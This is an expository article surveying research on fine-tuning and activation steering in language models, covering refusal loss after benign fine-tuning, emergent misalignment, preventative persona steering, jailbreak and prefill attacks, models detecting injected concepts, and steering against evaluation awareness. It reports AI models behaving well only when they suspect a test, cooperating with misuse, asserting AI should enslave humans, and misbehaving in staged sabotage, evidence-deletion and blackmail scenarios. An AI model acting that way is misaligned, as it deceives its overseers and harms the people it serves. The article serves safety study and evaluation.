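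Training to comply with formats may also make models more likely to invent an answer. Usman suggests this is why GPT-5.5 filled in every required field, but the evidence is indirect. Within the Claude family, Sonnet 4.6 invented reactions in 90% of trials with required fields, compared with 13% for the larger Opus 4.8 and none for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Size alone doesn't explain that pattern, so differences in training probably matter.

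Developers can also combine the two approaches. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask on during reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good complete outputs, and penalizes it for moving too far from the original model. In principle, the model can then learn to avoid allowed tokens that lead to bad answers, which a mask can't do by itself. In the venue example, it could learn to start with "Oslo".

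## Does fine-tuning have fewer side effects?

Training a model to follow a format avoids the distortions a mask causes, but further training also has side effects. On everyday measures, it often appears to have fewer than steering does. In SteerScope, LoRA added far more of a target concept than averaged-difference steering did, with a similar or smaller loss of relevance. The worst side effects of fine-tuning concern safety. Models can refuse fewer harmful requests after training on harmless data, and training on one narrow bad task can make them misbehave on unrelated topics. In the few experiments that compare steering and training on the same behavior, neither method is consistently better.

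### Refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear evidence, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that a customer with no bad intentions can make a chat model less safe by fine-tuning it on ordinary data. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a general collection of requests and answers, and then tested them on 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama. Training on Dolly, a similar collection, raised it by 19.4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11.5 points in Llama. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the models more harmful.

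Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might have forgotten their safety training, or that training them to be helpful might have worked against training them to be harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested the first explanation on a much larger scale, using 138 versions of eight models fine-tuned on five harmless datasets. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of these versions.

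How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of data. LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs across the seven main models, raising compliance by a median of 22 points. Training on school mathematics or medical exam questions mostly had little effect on refusals, although the mathematics data raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the general instruction datasets and a coding dataset raised compliance from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% with LoRA, and to between 54% and 84% with full fine-tuning.

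A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model has forgotten which requests are harmful. Cao's group therefore trained linear probes on each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned versions. They read the activations at two places: the last token of the request, and the last token of the chat template, where the model is about to start its answer. At each place they compared the separation d′, the same measure that Braun used for steering vectors, before and after training:

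retention = d′ after fine-tuning / d′ before

Retention at the end of the request was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, median retention was 0.38 in models with weakened refusals and 0.87 in the others. At that position, harmful requests had shifted toward the harmless side, and those that a model went on to answer had shifted furthest. Harmless requests had stayed in place.

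Forgetting is therefore a poor explanation. The information about harm is still in the activations, but less of it reaches the point where the answer begins. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the geometry of training. They argue that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that produces refusals, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and easy to recover.

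The result resembles refusal-direction ablation, which also left moral distinctions readable in the activations. In models with weakened refusals, separation along the refusal direction that Arditi's group defined fell to a median of 0.43 of its original value. Harmless fine-tuning can thus unintentionally reproduce part of the effect of ablation, though the evidence is correlational. The probes also work less well on requests from other datasets, where median retention at the end of the request was 0.84 in the weakened models.

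### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow bad task can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026; experiment first published in February 2025). Afterward the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to programming, for instance by asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

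The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't cause it, nor did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for example for a lesson. Models that had learned to comply with harmful requests didn't misbehave as broadly, and the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so emergent misalignment is a separate problem from the loss of refusals. Betley and colleagues suggest that models respond to the apparent intent behind the examples as well as their content. The rate of misaligned answers was near zero in weaker models and about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1.

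By late 2026 the effect looked real but very uneven. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test prompts on the same subject as the training data. For each behavior, they measured how much of the remaining room for misbehavior the training used up:

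shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60% of cases before training and 77% after, the shift is 0.43, although the rate has risen by only 17 points. This matters because the models already deceived in 46% to 70% of cases before training.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. The shift was near zero when models were trained on the same prompts with good answers, so neither fine-tuning in general nor the test prompts can explain it. Differences in susceptibility may not fully explain the two extremes. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, which may account for some of its bad answers. In Qwen3.8, LoRA changed the attention modules in only 16 of 64 layers, so the training may barely have affected how the model combines information across tokens. Each combination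 of model and dataset was run only once.

Fine-tuning also reduced the share of coherent answers by up to 26.5 percentage points, so steering isn't the only method that can garble text. The usual test for emergent misalignment, a set of eight open questions, missed some of the other changes. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18.

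Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment. Some attribute it to a bad persona already present in the model, others to the intent implied by the training data, and others to the training process itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has good evidence for the persona account. Before any fine-tuning, it identifies a small set of directions shared by four unrelated training domains. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* also finds that steering can produce broad misalignment, in some tests more than the fine-tuning used to derive the steering vector.

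Steering can also repair some of the damage done by fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. They then used two methods to steer it toward honesty with a vector from the original model. Both methods raised its score on an honesty test above the original level, but the misaligned rate fell only to 24.2% with one and 20.8% with the other, so the fine-tuning had evidently changed more than honesty.

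### Subtracting a trait or preventing it

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) compares overriding a trait at inference time with changing training to prevent it. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on data that teach such traits and tried two ways of limiting them. Subtracting the vector during generation reduced the trait but could also lower MMLU scores. Adding the vector during fine-tuning and leaving it out afterward, which Anthropic calls preventative steering, limited the trait with little or no loss on MMLU.

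It seems odd that adding a bad trait should stop a model from learning it. A simplified case with one dimension shows why. Suppose the training answers fit best when the activation lies s units further along the trait direction than in the original model. Steering supplies α of those units, and the change in the weights supplies w. The training error is smallest when

w + α = s

Fine-tuning starts at w = 0. If s is 3 and there is no steering, training pushes w up to 3, which puts the trait in the weights. If the software adds 3 units along this direction during training, the error is already at its minimum along it, so the gradient there is zero and w stays at 0. When the developer removes the vector after training, the model has no more of the trait than it had at the start. The model can still learn the rest of the data during training, because a constant vector can't supply things like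 individual facts.

The equation also implies that too large a dose leaves the model with less of the trait than before. With α = 4, for example, the weights learn −1. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, found a similar effect when they used the method on medical data that don't teach bad traits. Scores for flattery and hallucination fell from above zero to about zero, with a negligible effect on MMLU.

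Deleting a direction from the model's activations during training, as in the persona-subspace experiment, can work for a related reason. If the software erases everything along the direction, training can't reduce the error by changing the weights to write there. Deleting the same directions from the weight updates instead left misalignment at 26.6%.

Chen and Arditi also ran the clearest direct comparison. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it invent more answers to other questions. Both preventative steering and subtracting the vector during generation could bring hallucination back to its original level. When they did, the model answered 79% of the new-fact questions correctly with preventative steering, but only 37% with subtraction. Subtraction also lowered MMLU scores substantially.

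One likely reason is that stating a new fact and inventing one both require the model to say something its earlier training didn't support, so a vector that suppresses invention at every token can suppress new facts too. The comparison is fair because both methods reached the same level of hallucination, but it covers only one trait in one model.

### An audit of preventative steering

MMLU measures knowledge, so a stable score doesn't show whether refusals changed. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (November 2026) also checked three safety benchmarks in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that teach flattery or hallucination and added the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly, but the hallucination vector had a large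 effect on refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded after training.

| Model | Trained without the vector | Trained with the vector at strength 3 | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Compliance fell by 39 to 85 points, while hallucination, which the vector was supposed to prevent, fell by at most 30. Most of the change in refusals had occurred by a strength of 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96%.

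Much of this probably offset damage from the training itself. Training on the hallucination data had left the models far more compliant than training on the flattery data, after which HarmBench success rates were only 8%, 20% and 48%. Preventative steering may have blocked a loss of refusals that the training would otherwise have caused. That would be a welcome side effect, but a developer who monitored only MMLU, coherence and hallucination would have missed it.

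The flattery vector produced smaller changes, but they differed between safety benchmarks, so using only one would have been misleading for either model. In Llama, HarmBench success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, HarmBench success didn't change, while XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%.

The audit can't show whether preventative steering is safer than subtracting the vector during generation. Tang and colleagues tested subtraction on the original models, which had trait scores of 4% to 34%. They tested preventative steering on models in training, whose scores reached 89% to 100% without it, so the two methods never faced the same amount of the trait. They also ran the safety benchmarks only on preventative steering. Subtraction brought every trait score below 6% and kept coherence above 89%,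 except in Llama, where strong steering against hallucination cut coherence to 40%.

Each result comes from a single training run, and the audit reports no confidence intervals. Tang's group also steered only one layer per model, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may be why so much hallucination remained. For the larger Qwen model, Tang's group chose the layer by scaling up from the smaller model's layer instead of testing several.

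### Steering and training on logic problems

In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) tried both steering and fine-tuning to make models judge arguments by their logic alone, and the two methods performed about equally well. For example, if everything with fins lives in the desert and dolphins have fins, it follows that dolphins live in the desert, but models often call this argument invalid because its conclusion is false.

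The researchers wrote each argument a second time with letters in place of the nouns, such as "All X need Y". For each of several middle layers, they trained a small network to predict the activation on the abstract version, ĥ, from the activation on the ordinary one. During use, the software blends the prediction into the activation h:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αĥ

The push depends on the input, so this is closer to gated steering than to adding a constant vector. Maraia's group also fine-tuned the models with a variant of LoRA. Their score multiplies accuracy by one minus the gap in accuracy between problems where logic and plausibility agree and problems where they conflict. If there are equal numbers of each, a model that solves 95% of the first kind and 65% of the second has an accuracy of 80% and a score of 56%. The unmodified models scored between 30% and 52% in English. The table compares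 the methods on the same test data, after training in English only.

| Model | Test languages | Steering | Fine-tuning | Prompt to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 95.0 | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Six widely used languages | 85.4 | 84.6 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bengali, Swahili, Telugu | 65.3 | 70.1 | 55.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | English | 98.3 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Six widely used languages | 89.7 | 93.4 | 58.5 |
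| Gemma-2-9B | Bengali, Swahili, Telugu | 76.6 | 77.0 | 53.6 |
| Mistral-7B | English | 94.8 | 88.1 | 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Six widely used languages | 77.7 | 78.2 | 34.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Bengali, Swahili, Telugu | 56.5 | 53.7 | 50.0 |

Fine-tuning was ahead in six of the nine rows, mostly by small margins, and both methods easily beat prompting. Prompting did best at adding concepts, perhaps because a prompt can simply tell a model to mention baseball. It may do worse here because a model that reasons step by step can repeat its bias in the reasoning.

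At the best strengths, steering raised perplexity on ordinary text by up to 5%. On a multilingual version of MMLU, it reduced accuracy more on factual subjects than on reasoning, as one would expect of a method that suppresses content. Maraia and colleagues ran these checks at different steering strengths but not on the fine-tuned models, so their experiment shows that the two methods have similar target effects, but not which has fewer side effects. Steering also requires processing each prompt twice, once to predict the abstract activation and once to apply it.

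### Training a model to tolerate steering

Developers can also use fine-tuning to reduce the cost of later steering. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, reasoned that steering harms a model partly because its training never included steered activations. They therefore trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA to answer ordinary requests while random steering vectors were active, and penalized any departure from the original model's predictions:

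training loss = average of KL(steered new model ‖ unsteered original model)

Some training batches left steering off so that the model would also keep its abilities without it. If this training worked perfectly on every request, steering would no longer have any effect. In practice, it mainly canceled the effect on requests like those in the training data. Jailbreaks look different from those requests, so a vector that encourages refusal could still affect the model's answers to them.

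The table compares the original and prepared models with a model that the researchers fine-tuned for harmlessness on much of the same data they had used for the vector. The last column shows each model's score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

| Model | Steering strength | Ordinary jailbreaks that succeeded | Prefill attacks that succeeded | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
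| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| Prepared | none | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| Prepared | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| Prepared | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Fine-tuned for harmlessness | none | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |

At a strength of 0.75, the original and prepared models resisted both kinds of attack equally well, but the prepared one lost 1.5 points on MT-Bench instead of 1.9. At 0.5, preparation cut the loss from 0.5 points to 0.2. Preparation helped, but strong steering still hurt conversation considerably. Plain fine-tuning resisted ordinary jailbreaks better than any steered version here and barely affected conversation. Stickland and colleagues therefore recommend steering as an addition to fine-tuning, not a replacement.

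One advantage of the prepared model over one fine-tuned for a single goal is that a developer could prepare it once and choose the steering vectors later. The researchers steered it, without further training, against accepting answers that a user had suggested. It accepted fewer of these answers and answered more questions correctly than the original model did at the same steering strength.

A separate safety classifier reduced the side effects of steering without preparing the model first. When the software steered the model only on requests that the classifier marked as unsafe, the original model did about as well as the prepared one. However, this classifier correctly marked every MT-Bench question as safe, and a less accurate one would sometimes trigger steering on ordinary requests.

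### Undoing, adjusting and noticing the changes

Steering and a separate LoRA file are both easy to switch off, while undoing full fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights. But undoing either kind of fine-tuning removes the intended behavior along with the side effects, because the same weight changes cause both. Preventative steering has the same drawback, since no vector is left to remove after training.

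Inference-time steering is also easy to adjust, and software can give each request in a batch its own vector and strength. The strength of preventative steering has to be set before training, so Tang's group needed 13 training runs for each trait and model to compare 13 strengths, including zero.

The effects of excessive steering are often visible in the text, but detecting weaker resistance to jailbreaks takes a dedicated test. The side effects of fine-tuning can be even harder to detect. Betley's group produced models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. Tests without the trigger would not reveal the misalignment.

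Side effects of fine-tuning can sometimes be predicted before training or detected while it is under way. Anthropic's researchers used persona vectors to pick out conversations likely to teach a trait, including some that a language model judge had not flagged, and confirmed the predictions by training on those conversations. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. During training, the frozen probes from Cao's group can detect weakened refusals without the model having to generate any answers. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, median retention at the end of the template had already fallen to 0.50 after 25 of 200 training steps, when compliance had risen only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

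The probes can rank fine-tuned versions of one model, but the same reading can mean different things in different models. Fine-tuning results can also vary between training runs. Cao and colleagues found that runs differing only in their random seed could end up 26 points apart in harmful compliance. Developers therefore need to run safety tests on every new fine-tuned model, whereas they need to retest a steering vector when they change its strength or the underlying model.

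## Can a model tell that it is being steered?

Safety tests of a steered model usually assume that the model can't detect the steering. If it can, the test is harder to interpret, because the detection itself may change the model's behavior. Experiments since 2025 show that some models report steering more often when it is present than when it is absent, but they miss most cases without special training or a helpful prompt. It is less clear what they detect, because much of the evidence fits a general sensitivity to anything unusual, which an odd prompt can trigger as easily as an altered activation.

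### Concept injection

In concept injection, a researcher adds a steering vector for a concept and asks the model whether it notices. Lindsey ran this test on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To make a vector for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

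Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one.

A steered model can also find out that it is being steered by reading its own output, as in the restarts described earlier. Lindsey therefore counted an answer only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept. When he injected a vector made from text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It also described the thought as overly intense, but Lindsey warns that the model may make up such details.

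Detection depends heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without. Two of the 50 answers under injection suggested that it had recognized the concept as something in its own state. This test is closer to ordinary use than one that first explains concept injection, since nobody explains it to a deployed model.

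### Where the ability comes from

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in open models, mainly Gemma-3-27B, using 500 concepts. One dull explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point along a direction d that makes the model say yes. In that case, the difference between two concept vectors and its reverse could never both trigger detection, because

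(a − b)·d = −(b − a)·d

With pairs of easily detected concepts, both did so 23% of the time. Detection must therefore involve more than one direction, although a single direction accounts for a good part of it.

Macar's group traced the behavior to two sets of features. "Gate" features make the model answer no by default. An injection activates "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these converge on the same gates. Naming the injected concept depends mostly on other, later parts of the network.

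The ability to detect steering seems to be a by-product of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Before any such training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a copy of the model from each training stage, false alarms were still more common than correct detections after fine-tuning on example answers. After preference training, correct detections exceeded false alarms by 9.8 percentage points, and the subject of the training data hardly mattered.

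Refusal training seems to suppress detection. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's refusal direction, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They attribute this to models learning to deny having thoughts or internal states in the same way that they learn to decline requests. Refusal-direction ablation therefore changes what a model reports about itself, a side effect that tests of knowledge and reasoning would miss.

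### How much the prompt matters

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a stricter design in *Latent Introspection*. They steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then switched the steering off and asked the model about it. The text of that exchange was the same every time, so the only trace of the steering was in the model's stored activations. They also measured the probability that the model would answer "yes" instead of sampling answers.

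With a plain question, this probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the researchers added a document that explained how a transformer can draw on its earlier activations and summarized Lindsey's results, the probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

The group used the logit lens to read earlier layers and found that "yes" became very likely around layer 60 of 64, then lost most of its probability in the final two or three layers. They suspect that training suppresses the "yes" answer but did not test this.

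No prompt works best for every model. The document that helped Qwen cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. For Qwen, a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient worked well without the document, and best when meaningless filler text replaced it. A model that reports nothing under one prompt may therefore still give a usable signal under another.

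### Does steering just make models say yes?

Steering can make a model more likely to answer "yes" regardless of the question. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it detected an injected thought, along with questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, steering raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by almost exactly the same amount on both kinds of question (correlation 0.999). This model's apparent ability to detect injected thoughts was therefore entirely a bias toward "yes".

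Lindsey had run a similar control on Claude and found no increase in "yes" answers. In Pearson-Vogel's experiment, steering shifted the answers to factual questions by less than 0.2 points. This is weak evidence that steering doesn't make "yes" more likely in general, because a model can be so sure of a fact that even a strong push barely changes the probability of its answer. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% takes a push of about 4.4 logits, but the same push would raise it from 0.001% to only 0.08%. On questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, steering shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. Under several prompts, it shifted these answers more than the answer about injection.

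A constant push toward "yes" doesn't fit all of the Qwen results, however. It would have raised "yes" under the plain question from 0.2% to about 14%, but the actual figure was 0.3%, so any bias would have to depend on the prompt.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, looked for that kind of bias in two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They kept the story about injected thoughts but changed the question. At many layers, the steered Qwen model was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. Even at one of the better layers, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injection more often, 54% of the time averaged over steering strengths. Some real detection remains after these controls,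 but the raw rate of self-reports overstates it.

Asking a model which sentence was steered avoids the problem, because a push toward "yes" can't favor one sentence over another. Hahami's group showed models five numbered sentences, applied steering to one, and asked for its number. They steered each position in turn, so a habit of choosing the first or last sentence wouldn't raise the overall score. Llama-8B, whose yes-or-no answers had been worthless, chose correctly about 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The 3-billion-parameter version reached about 65%, and the 1-billion-parameter version did no better than chance.

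These figures come from the best layer and strength for each model. In a version with ten sentences, where guessing would score 10%, Llama-8B averaged 16.8% over all the settings tested. The test also doesn't show what the model detects, because a steered sentence might attract more attention than its neighbors.

### A concept, or just something odd?

Models often report an injection and then name the wrong concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, Qwen named the right one in at most 14% of trials at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models detected injections by reading the concept, even their wrong guesses should be related to it.

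A steered model may name the injected word correctly because steering makes it more likely to say that word. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by writing the word into the model's earlier reply. In Qwen, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped steering at the end of the prompt, correct naming dropped sharply. They conclude that models first detect an anomaly and then work out its content by other means, and they compare this to the theory that people often invent explanations for their own mental processes.

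Pearson-Vogel's results point partly the other way. With steering off, the Qwen model did better than chance at picking the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, shuffled each time. A simple bias toward saying "death" wouldn't lead it to the right number. But the concept could persist in the stored activations and influence the choice without the model detecting the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Detection was no better than chance under the prompt that made the injected concept easiest to recover.

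Random vectors help separate the two possibilities. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 detected them only when they were four times as strong as the usual concept vectors, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. So some disturbances are easier to detect than others, even if the model can't identify the ones it detects.

### Altered activations or altered text?

If a model is tested only on normal trials and steered trials, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials, so its answers can't show which of the two it is detecting. In May 2026, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that left the activations unaltered but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept.

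When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had to choose between an injected thought and no intervention, they did at least as well as one would expect from Lindsey's results. They raised few false alarms on normal trials and detected a fair share of injections, but they often classified the obsessive prompts as injections. When the researchers added a third answer, manipulation of the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two choices but also failed when given three.

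This objection is the hardest to answer, because neither controlling for a bias toward "yes" nor asking for the injection's location addresses it. One of Pearson-Vogel's results supports it. Qwen evidently couldn't identify what the researchers had done to it, since its accuracy was 84% when they supplied the helpful document and falsely said they had fine-tuned its weights toward a concept, compared with 70% when they described the injection truthfully.

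Singh's group did not test Claude, because outsiders can't alter its activations. Lindsey found that Claude models could copy out a sentence correctly while also naming an unrelated concept injected over the same words, so they didn't mistake the injection for text. But he never asked them whether the text or the injection had caused an oddity. Singh and colleagues conclude only that these tests can't establish introspection, not that models lack it. They point out that a rule that flagged any activation that was too long would also detect steering, without any self-monitoring.

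That distinction matters a great deal for claims about introspection but less for safety testing, because even a crude alarm could change how a model behaves during a test.

### Training models to detect steering

Models detect steering much better when they are trained to do so. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) used LoRA to train seven models to report and name injected concepts. The best one, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts absent from its training data and correctly named 71% of them. None of the models reported an injection on unsteered inputs in that test.

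Rivera and Africa tested whether models that can detect steering are also better at resisting it. They steered five such models toward wrong answers to factual questions.

| Model | Injections detected, before → after training | Steered to the wrong answer, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% → 90.8% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 95.5% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% → 50.0% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
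| Llama-3-8B | 8.1% → 43.3% | 33.0% → 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% → 85.5% | 24.2% → 28.6% |

Every trained model was easier to steer than its untrained version. This is partly because strong steering garbles an untrained model's answers, and a garbled answer doesn't count as the intended wrong one. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5-32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly. Training had also rewarded the models for reporting an injection, but never for answering correctly despite one. Over Gemma's later layers, the effects of different injected vectors gradually turned toward one shared direction, which the model could report but apparently didn't use to undo the steering.

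The training also had side effects. Gemma's score on MMLU fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Scaling the LoRA correction to 0.9 of its size recovered some of the loss without reducing detection. Even without steering, Qwen2.5-32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, compared with 1% before. This resembles the loss of refusals after training on harmless data.

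Trained detection also generalizes poorly to vectors unlike those used in training. Gemma detected 64% to 96% of vectors made by other methods when they pointed in much the same direction as the training vectors, but at most 9% when they didn't.

Hahami's group trained small Llama models to find the steered sentence, with less damage to other abilities. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6% (guessing gives 10%). A related version of the training raised its score at judging which of two injections was stronger, a task it had not practiced, from 30.2% to 52.2%. The researchers present this as generalization, but the final score is close to the 50% that guessing would give.

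### Steering against evaluation awareness

Models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test, and good behavior in such a scenario may not carry over to real use. Developers therefore also use steering to suppress a model's internal signs of this awareness and check whether it behaves worse.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its report on the model's abilities and safety, describes an early version of this experiment. The researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four were differences between pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. They steered the model away from each vector in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence against itself.

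Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said in over 80% of the scenarios that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made these remarks much rarer, and suppressing some of them also caused misbehavior, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten randomly chosen SAE features of matching strength reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehavior. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

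In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehavior rose from zero to one or a few cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance. It stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, suppressing certain vectors made Sonnet 4.5 more willing to follow harmful instructions, but the model didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a more uniform design. The researchers used four vectors, with control vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. At every layer, they steered about as strongly as they could without producing strange output.

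Only the vector contrasting a test with a conversation had a clear effect in the automated audits. Suppressing it caused a moderate increase in misaligned behavior, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In staged scenarios that invited the model to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or commit blackmail, misbehavior stayed near zero under every vector. Deception of users and flattery also stayed near zero in separate tests.

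Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a tool that translates activations into text, to look for unspoken signs that the steered model was aware of being tested in the blackmail scenario. Steering nearly eliminated remarks about being tested, but it only reduced unspoken awareness, which remained fairly common. The good results in that scenario therefore don't show how Opus 4.6 would act if it believed the situation was real.

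Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Mythos Preview later in 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary, steering again increased cooperation with misuse and had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still has significant evaluation awareness and doesn't always put it into words.

### What does worse behavior mean?

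A steered model that behaves worse may be behaving as it would in real use. Anthropic takes this possibility seriously for Opus 4.6 but offers the alternative explanation that checking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognizes attempts at misuse. If so, the model would also run this check in real use, and the steering would have disabled a working safeguard. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this shouldn't be hard to test. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness after reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

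The steering may also have done damage unrelated to evaluation awareness. What the experiment measures is a sum:

change in behavior = effect of reduced awareness + side effects of the vector

The control vectors show that the second term is small for a typical vector, but not that it is small for the vector in question. Ong's group found that side effects vary widely between steering vectors, and vectors for purposes as harmless as JSON formatting have weakened refusals in other models. Weakened refusals would appear as greater cooperation with misuse. Steering Opus 4.6 away from "test" also steers it toward "conversation with a user", which might make it more obliging for reasons unrelated to tests. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, the random features matched the other SAE features in strength, but not the four prompt-pair vectors.

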